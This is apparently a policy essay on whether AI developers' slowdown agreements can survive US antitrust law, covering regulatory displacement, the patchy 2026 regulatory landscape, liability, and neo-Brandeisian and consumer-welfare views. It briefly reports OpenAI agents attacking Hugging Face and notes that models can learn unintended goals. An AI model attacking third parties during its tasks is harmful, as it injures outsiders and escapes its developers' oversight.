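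Not every regulator displaces antitrust law. In *Philadelphia National Bank*, the Supreme Court blocked the merger even though the Comptroller of the Currency had approved it. In *Silver* (1963), the Court let an antitrust claim proceed against the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off a dealer without a fair hearing, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. ABA Journal's *SG View Fails in Antitrust Case* quotes a legal reporter who thinks the deference in *Credit Suisse* could spread to telecommunications and environmental law.

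### Trinko

A regulator can weaken an antitrust claim even when Congress has expressly kept antitrust law in force. A 1996 statute required local telephone companies to share their networks with competitors. In late 1999, competitors complained that Verizon was leaving their orders unfilled. After federal and New York regulators investigated, Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury and owed the competitors $10 million. The day after Verizon settled with the federal regulator, a law firm that bought its phone service from AT&T sued Verizon for monopolization.

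The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) held that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 gave Verizon no immunity, because the Act included a clause preserving antitrust law. The law firm still lost, because it was asking for a new exception to the rule that companies need not help their competitors, and the Court thought that antitrust suits add little where regulators already prevent and remedy harm to competition. It called the telephone regulators "an effective steward of the antitrust function".

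The Court used that phrase to mean protecting competition, which matters for AI. It said that antitrust suits are worth their disadvantages when nothing in the regulations protects competition. An AI agency that considered only safety would not do so, and *Trinko* would therefore give developers little help. The Court also noted that agreements between companies raise greater concerns than one company's refusal to deal with its rivals, so a slowdown agreement would get closer scrutiny than Verizon did.

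### Why a regulator might do better

Economists have a rule, associated with Jan Tinbergen, that a government generally needs at least as many policy tools as it has goals. A judge who can only allow or ban a slowdown agreement has one tool for two goals, safety and competition. A legislature could use two tools, requiring safety tests and leaving antitrust law to keep prices down. For the same reason, a tax combined with competition did better than monopoly in the earlier example of the polluting monopolist.

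An agency could also employ engineers, inspect models before anything goes wrong, and change its rules as it learned. Its rules would bind every developer in the country, whereas developers who stay out of a voluntary agreement need not slow down. Voters can replace the legislators who set the agency's goals but not the executives who negotiate a slowdown.

These are good reasons to prefer a regulator to a court or a cartel, but regulators make mistakes too. Amodei acknowledges in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. He also points out that Congress can take several years to pass legislation, while AI went from barely writing coherent code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. A national regulator also has little control over developers abroad.

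### The Chamber of Commerce's experts

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November 2026. For different reasons, they mostly opposed a formal exemption for slowdown agreements but were open to guidance.

One respondent thought the real issue was safety policy and the best answer was regulation in advance. Another saw no need for an exemption because a standard-setting body might deal with safety under existing law. A third warned of a "long history" of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards, as the smog case illustrates.

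The sharpest objection came from a respondent who opposed asking antitrust agencies to balance safety against competition at all. The respondent considered such balancing "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies" and thought the engineers' case arguably barred it. If safety could justify a loss of competition, other social goals might too. But the respondent preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can a statute.

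Guidance would have to avoid that balancing, so it could cover shared testing more easily than a delay. Several respondents suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would reassure companies about the government but would not stop private plaintiffs like those in *Buist* from suing. The agencies are also updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

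The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2025) listed 25 panelists, many of them former enforcement officials, who answer anonymously and can skip any question. In November, the Chamber published seven quotations without saying how many people had replied, so "most respondents" could mean four people or more than a dozen. The answers are useful for their arguments but offer little evidence of how common each view is among antitrust experts.

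The Chamber had also joined an earlier brief on the issue, supporting the banks in *Credit Suisse* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae*).

### Is there a regulator?

The argument for leaving AI risk to a regulator depends on there being one. In December 2026, the US federal government had a voluntary framework for testing new models. Under the executive order behind it, the government asks companies to share previews of powerful models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers models' hacking abilities.

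The White House finished its AI framework in August but would not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In November the administration declined to produce key documents for a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This secrecy weakens the democratic case for regulation. It would also be hard to persuade a court that antitrust law conflicts with a framework that companies are free to ignore.

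The government has sometimes used stronger powers. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October article in Lawfare describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. This shows officials can stop a release, but they acted case by case, and nothing suggests they were supervising agreements between developers.

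State laws are more open but less powerful. Amodei describes the California, New York and Illinois statutes as transparency laws. The trade publication The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster summarize their requirements. The EU has gone further, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

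| Law or framework | Main provisions | Can officials stop a release? | Can they slow training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | Companies may share new models early | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans; report critical incidents within 15 days | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish safety plans; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No | No |
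| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus yearly outside audits from 2028 | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Commission can evaluate models and fine providers | Yes, in the EU | Doubtful |

Some lawyers argue that the EU law exempts research, which might put a developer's internal testing beyond the Commission's reach.

None of these laws seems strong enough to block a US antitrust suit over a slowdown agreement. The federal framework creates no duties that could conflict with antitrust law. A state can shield companies from federal antitrust law only if it clearly intends to replace competition and actively supervises what the companies do. Requiring companies to publish a safety plan meets neither condition. EU law does not bind an American court, and even in Europe, competition law applies if regulation leaves companies free to choose how they behave, as the EU's highest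 court held in *Deutsche Telekom* (2010).

Amodei has proposed something closer to an SEC for AI, modeled on the agency that certifies aircraft. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Such an agency would probably satisfy the first, second and fourth considerations in *Credit Suisse* if a dispute concerned the release of a dangerous model. The case would be weaker for a joint pause in training, unless Congress also gave the agency power over that.

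If the agency itself ordered a delay, companies would not need antitrust immunity. Whether regulation displaces antitrust law would matter if companies coordinated voluntarily under the agency's supervision. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating in the statute whether antitrust law still applied, as it did for telephone companies.

Some senators have tried to act sooner by adding an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill, as Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's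 *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be consistent, since a company might want an exemption only until regulation arrives. But a permanent exemption would give companies less reason to push for regulation.

### Making developers pay

The government could also make developers bear more of the harm they cause, which would give each company its own reason to slow down without any agreement. The Los Angeles Times reported that on November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. A judge in such a case can examine something that has already happened, which is much easier than forecasting a catastrophe.

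Unlike liability, a tax that the government collects in advance still works when a disaster would bankrupt the developer, but a simple tax doesn't reward care. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. Spending $2 billion on safety would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected harm from $10 billion to $1 billion, so the spending is worthwhile for society.

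| Policy | Developer's expected cost if careless | Expected cost if careful, including the $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Flat tax of $5 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| Liability, limited to the company's $1 trillion | $1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Tax equal to the expected harm | $10 billion | $3 billion |

Only the last policy gives the developer a financial reason to be careful. A flat tax might discourage a company from building the system, but once the company goes ahead, the tax is the same whatever it spends on safety. To charge the right amount, the government would have to estimate each model's risk, and METR's reviews show how hard that is. A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, but careful and careless developers would pay the same for a training run of the same size.

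The economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles (2026) study AI systems whose harm to outsiders is very uncertain. They find that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval is enough alone. If tests are cheap, combining them with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when developers cannot pay for all the damage. That is encouraging for a system like the one Amodei proposes, if people could still sue after a model passed its tests. But tests that reliably reveal catastrophic risk may not exist yet.

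### Crane's prediction

In the long run, regulation might replace much of antitrust law whether or not AI proves dangerous. Crane (2024), in *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, argues that antitrust law relies on four assumptions that AI and related technologies will undermine:

- competitive markets are the best way to learn what customers want and which producers are efficient;
- competition gives companies the right incentives;
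- the economy doesn't have to end up in the hands of a few giant companies; and
- the law can detect and stop anticompetitive conduct.

He gives the example of an AI that sets prices for an ice cream machine on a beach. Its owner tells it to maximize profits without ever selling below cost. The AI learns to cut prices to just above cost whenever other vendors appear, and the vendors stop coming. The machine is now the only seller on the beach, but nobody planned to drive out competitors and the prices were never illegally low.

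Crane expects governments to respond by regulating the goals companies give their AI systems. A regulator might order a dominant company's AI to maximize the total gains to society and distribute them according to a set formula. He thinks this is the most likely eventual outcome but admits that his predictions are speculative. He also expects antitrust law to survive in some form for a generation or more.

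His examples of people who might share the gains are shareholders, managers, employees and customers. The list leaves out bystanders, as does the usual measure of total welfare. A regulator could include them, but would have to decide how to weigh a small risk to everyone against a large benefit to customers.

The proposal also depends on Crane's claim that an AI system's goals are easy to read because programmers have to write them down. That claim fits the ice cream machine better than today's most capable models, which can learn goals their developers did not intend. For example, a regulator who checked OpenAI's instructions to its agents would presumably have found no order to attack Hugging Face.

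## Anti-monopoly critics of the standard: a 2026 plan for AI safety talks without an exemption

Some of the firmest opposition to an antitrust exemption for AI companies comes from people who also want to abandon the consumer welfare standard. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request for one a "ruse". They proposed a way to structure safety talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington".

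Neo-Brandeisian critics want antitrust to protect more than just buyers, a goal that could extend to bystanders. Even so, a slowdown agreement would probably fare at least as badly under the legal test they favor as under the consumer welfare standard.

### What the critics object to

The school takes its name from Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939 who thought that giant companies threatened democracy as well as their customers. Lina Khan revived his ideas in "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox" (2017), which she published as a law student. One of her examples was Amazon's campaign against Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, in which Amazon cut its diaper prices by up to 30 percent. Quidsi struggled to keep up and agreed in 2010 to sell itself to Amazon, which later scaled back its discounts. A judge who looked only at prices would have seen nothing wrong until the competitor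 was gone. Khan suggested either stricter rules for dominant platforms or regulating them like utilities.

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, made a more political argument in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). His objection, which applies even when prices are low, is that extreme concentration feeds inequality and can help dictators, as when German industrial monopolies supported Hitler.

Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission and said in that role that there was "no exemption from the laws prohibiting collusion", according to Gulf News' *Antitrust enforcers concerned many promising AI startups depend heavily on tech giants*.

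### Protecting competition instead of measuring welfare

Glick and colleagues compare the consumer welfare standard with the neo-Brandeisians' preferred alternative, the protect competition standard. They divide the evidence in an antitrust case into the structure of the market, the conduct of the companies, and performance, meaning results such as prices and output. A judge applying the protect competition standard considers only structure and conduct. Conduct fails the standard if it reduces the number of actual or potential rivals, or weakens their opportunity or incentive to compete. The judge doesn't ask whether customers ended up better off, because on this view Congress has already decided that rivalry brings lower prices, more innovation, room for small businesses and dispersed power.

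A judge who applies the consumer welfare standard also starts with harm to competition, but may excuse that harm if the conduct raised output and lowered prices. Glick and colleagues therefore think the two tests overlap a great deal, and that people can argue for strong or weak enforcement under either. The table applies both tests to some examples.

| Conduct | Consumer welfare standard | Protect-competition test |
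|---|---|---|
| Rivals fix a price | Illegal | Illegal |
| A merger removes a strong rival but lowers prices | May be legal | Probably illegal |
| Rivals agree to delay every new model by six months | Probably illegal, with a small chance for a defense based on quality | Illegal |
| Rivals publish joint safety tests | Probably legal | Probably legal |
| One company pauses alone | Legal | Legal |

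In an earlier example, a delay deprived each customer of $5 worth of features and prevented $7 worth of harmful errors. A judge who applied the consumer welfare standard and accepted safety as part of quality could approve the delay. Under the protect-competition test, the judge would not weigh those figures, because the companies had given up their incentive to release a better model first. The difference matters only if a court applies the rule of reason, since the delay would be illegal under the per se rule whichever test the judge preferred.

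The neo-Brandeisians thus have wider goals than defenders of the consumer welfare standard but would let judges consider less evidence. A California Law Revision Commission draft recommendation on companies that monopolize a market takes the same approach. According to *Antitrust Undone* (Barnett 2026), a defense of the standard for the technology think tank ITIF, the draft names fair competition as a goal but would stop courts from considering efficiencies "for other persons or in other markets". That would write much of the bar on out-of-market benefits into state law, though for the conduct of single companies and not for agreements.

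Brandeis was more flexible about agreements. His opinion in *Chicago Board of Trade* (1918) upheld a rule grain traders had adopted that set the price of certain after-hours purchases at the day's closing bid, so they had agreed not to compete on price during those hours. Brandeis asked whether a restriction "merely regulates and perhaps thereby promotes competition" or may suppress it, and Wu has proposed building the protect-competition test on that question. A standard two-week testing period before each release might pass as a rule about when companies compete, but a six-month halt to training would be much harder to describe that way.

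### Is the request a ruse?

AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption just to talk about safety, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without one. An agreement to slow down is more likely to need one. Yet Amodei asked for a waiver for safety conversations, the part of his plan that needs one least, which gives critics some reason for suspicion.

But even talking carries some legal risk, as *Buist* shows. An article in Lawfare argues that cautious companies may avoid cooperating merely because they think enforcers might act. It suggests that Congress create safe harbors for safety work, perhaps modeled on the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Khan's FTC and the Justice Department added to the uncertainty in December 2024, when they withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them.

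The companies may also have mixed motives. A joint delay would let each of them postpone billions of dollars in training spending without falling behind, whether or not it improved safety. An executive could sincerely fear a catastrophe and still welcome the savings. The government could test their sincerity with conditions, such as spending the savings on safety research and cutting the price of existing models during the delay. A company that wanted only the commercial benefit would have little reason to accept them.

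In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and anti-monopoly campaigner, makes a broader case against special treatment for AI companies. She objects that they want antitrust immunity, their own regulator and federal limits on state law, all of which would free them from rules that bind everyone else. She argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that ordinary liability already discourages dangerous products because investors won't fund a company that expects ruinous lawsuits. She also wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to sue, so that an industry that captured the federal government would still face some enforcement.

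Her point about capture is strong, but liability deters investors less than she suggests. If investors put $10 billion into a developer with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts it, their expected loss from the disaster is $100 million, whether the damage is $20 billion or $20 trillion. They may accept that for a good chance of doubling their money. Investors have kept funding the leading developers since 2023, when the heads of several signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction.

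Teachout also fears that collusion would weaken liability. Companies that had agreed on a safety standard could argue in court that they did what everyone else did. US courts don't have to accept that defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied radios. But a jury may still find it hard to call a company careless when all its rivals took the same precautions.

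### What talks could cover

An old lumber case suggests how safety talks could go wrong. In *American Column & Lumber* (1921), about 365 hardwood mills sent their trade association detailed reports of their sales, prices, stocks and production. The association circulated the figures and held regular meetings, and its statistics manager repeatedly warned members against producing too much. The Supreme Court held that this was an illegal scheme to restrict output. Brandeis dissented. He thought the mills were only learning about their market, and that stopping "a multitude of small rivals" from cooperating might push them to merge.

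AI companies that exchanged reports on how their models fail would be doing something quite different from what the mills did. If they also exchanged training schedules, a warning about the dangers of the next model could work much like the mills' warnings about overproduction. Talks would be easier to defend if an outside evaluator collected the information, shared what it learned about dangers but not the schedules, and published minutes. The evaluator could also include smaller developers, who might otherwise suspect the leaders of writing rules to suit themselves. The leaders could find little support even in Brandeis's dissent, because it concerned a multitude of small rivals and they are four of the world's most powerful AI companies.

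Such talks could spread good safety practices, but a company that learned of a serious danger would still have to decide alone whether to delay its product.

### Suspicion in the Trump administration

Republican officials have been just as wary. On September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chair, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Ferguson also said that President Trump would set AI policy. The administration later called the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360.

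Critics worry more about the two requests together than about either alone. An exemption lets the leading companies coordinate, but outsiders can still undercut them. Strict regulation can keep outsiders away, but the leaders still have to compete with one another. With both, the leaders could agree to go slower while newcomers couldn't afford to enter the market. If complying with safety rules cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales and 50 percent at one with $100 million.

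A slowdown may need the same combination to work, because the leaders achieve little by pausing if less careful developers overtake them. A government that wanted safety without shielding the leaders from competition could let them coordinate only for a limited time, and base its rules on a model's danger rather than its developer's size.

The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has sounded less hostile than others in the administration. In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* quoted him as open to "creative solutions" when companies cite national security or competition with China. He would not comment on reported cooperation among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies from copying their work, but said his division monitors such things.

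### When concentration is itself the danger

Neo-Brandeisians also make safety arguments. Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) warns that AI agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. A company that controlled by far the most capable AI might be able to dominate a government, which many AI researchers would count as a catastrophe in itself. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those in the railroad industry could also lead to concentration, because dominant companies could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

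A concentrated industry also creates single points of failure. Suppose every hospital in a country relies on the same AI model, which has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. There is then a 1 percent chance that all the hospitals fail at once. If the hospitals are split equally among ten such models that fail independently, there is almost a 10 percent chance that at least one model fails, but when one does, patients can go to the other nine-tenths of the hospitals. The average number of hospital failures is the same, but it is almost impossible for all the hospitals to fail at once.

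Diversity protects people in this example because each failure stays contained. But adding developers can raise the risk if any one model could cause a disaster everywhere, as in the earlier comparison of two companies with ten. An anti-monopoly policy could therefore reduce the danger of a dictator or a nationwide outage but increase the danger of losing control of an AI system.

A slowdown agreement lies between competition and monopoly. The companies stay separate, so no single one controls the technology, but together they decide how quickly everyone else gets it. Neo-Brandeisians regard this kind of private government as a harm even when the decision is wise.

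### Regulating AI like a utility

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, look beyond lawsuits to the rules that governments have long applied to networks and utilities. They argue for acting before companies cause harm, partly because an entrenched monopolist could more easily resist regulation. Their remedies include separating parts of the industry, requiring equal treatment of customers, controlling prices and product quality, creating public competitors, and giving more people a say in how AI companies are run. They designed these remedies mainly to address private power, so the effect on catastrophic risk is uncertain.

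Separation might slow AI development as a side effect. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests that governments could stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. That would remove one source of money for large training runs without requiring an agreement among competitors. A cloud computing company with no stake in any developer might also be more willing to report a dangerous customer, although it would still want the customer's business.

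A duty to treat customers equally would prevent a cloud company from cutting off a rival, but might also force it to rent computers to a reckless developer. Legislators could let cloud companies refuse customers on safety grounds, but a dominant company might use safety as a pretext, as Epic accused Apple of doing.

The advantage of price regulation is that a utility commission could order the extra $60 safety charge from the earlier free-rider example, which the companies could not legally agree on themselves. California regulators similarly let electric utilities add the cost of preventing wildfires to all customers' bills, and that prevention also protects people who aren't customers.

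However, utility regulation can encourage the wrong investments. Regulators often let a utility earn a fixed return on its capital. If they allow 10 percent and the utility can raise money at 8 percent, each extra billion dollars of equipment brings it $20 million a year. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this can lead a utility to use too much capital. For an AI developer, more capital would mean more chips and data centers, which it needs to train a more powerful model.

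A lack of competition does not guarantee care either. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility with regulated prices, neglected a transmission line that was nearly a century old. In November 2018 a worn hook on the line broke and started a fire that killed 85 people. Facing about $30 billion in claims, the company filed for bankruptcy two months later. It had not been racing competitors, and its regulators had the power to inspect the line.

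A public AI developer could wait because it would not need profits, but it could also become another competitor in the race. Democratic governance would help bystanders only if they had votes. A cooperative owned by its subscribers might balance speed and safety in much the same way as the consumer welfare standard does.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the consumer welfare standard don't claim that it covers every harm. Barnett lists among its core features that it excludes "social harms that do not involve injury to competition", so on his account it leaves out catastrophic risk by design. He argues that judges make fewer mistakes when they stick to evidence about price, output, quality and innovation, and that rules against bigness stop companies from lowering costs and funding risky research. In the *Journal of Corporation Law*, Barnett (2026) calls early enforcement against AI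 companies "precrime antitrust", after the police in the film *Minority Report* who arrest people before they commit crimes.

Barnett's main evidence is that the United States has produced far more leading technology companies since the late 1970s than Europe, where antitrust law is stricter with dominant companies. This is weak evidence about antitrust, though he calls it a natural experiment, because the two economies also differ in their capital markets, languages and labor laws. He also measures success by innovation, which is reasonable for smartphones, but people who want AI to slow down doubt that faster innovation in AI is good.

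Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, dispute the factual basis for treating AI as a utility. A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. AI resembles one because it has high fixed costs, as railroads do. Narechania and Sitaraman also worry that a leading company will collect more data from its users, improve its model, and so attract still more users.

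Goldstein and Salib answer that other developers can match the best model about six months later for a fraction of the cost, and often give their models away. They add that progress now depends less on user data than on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks in virtual environments that engineers build. Followers limit what the leader can charge and for how long, even though one company could serve everyone more cheaply than two, which would each have to pay for training. ICLE's *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* likewise describes an industry "defined by entry, rivalry, experimentation, and rapid technological change".

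Goldstein and Salib would leave AI companies' market power alone for now, partly because some of it may encourage innovation, as a patent does. They think regulating prices and quality would be especially harmful. In this argument, they weigh high prices against the incentive to innovate and leave out bystanders, even though both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk.

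If Goldstein and Salib are right about fast followers, a slowdown agreement's harm to buyers and its benefit to bystanders would both last only until the followers caught up. How soon they caught up would depend on why they can follow so quickly. Goldstein and Salib point to steady improvements in training methods and the falling cost of reaching a given level of ability, which would continue while the leaders waited. If followers also rely on copying the leaders, a pause at the frontier would slow them too, increasing both the benefit to bystanders and the harm to buyers.
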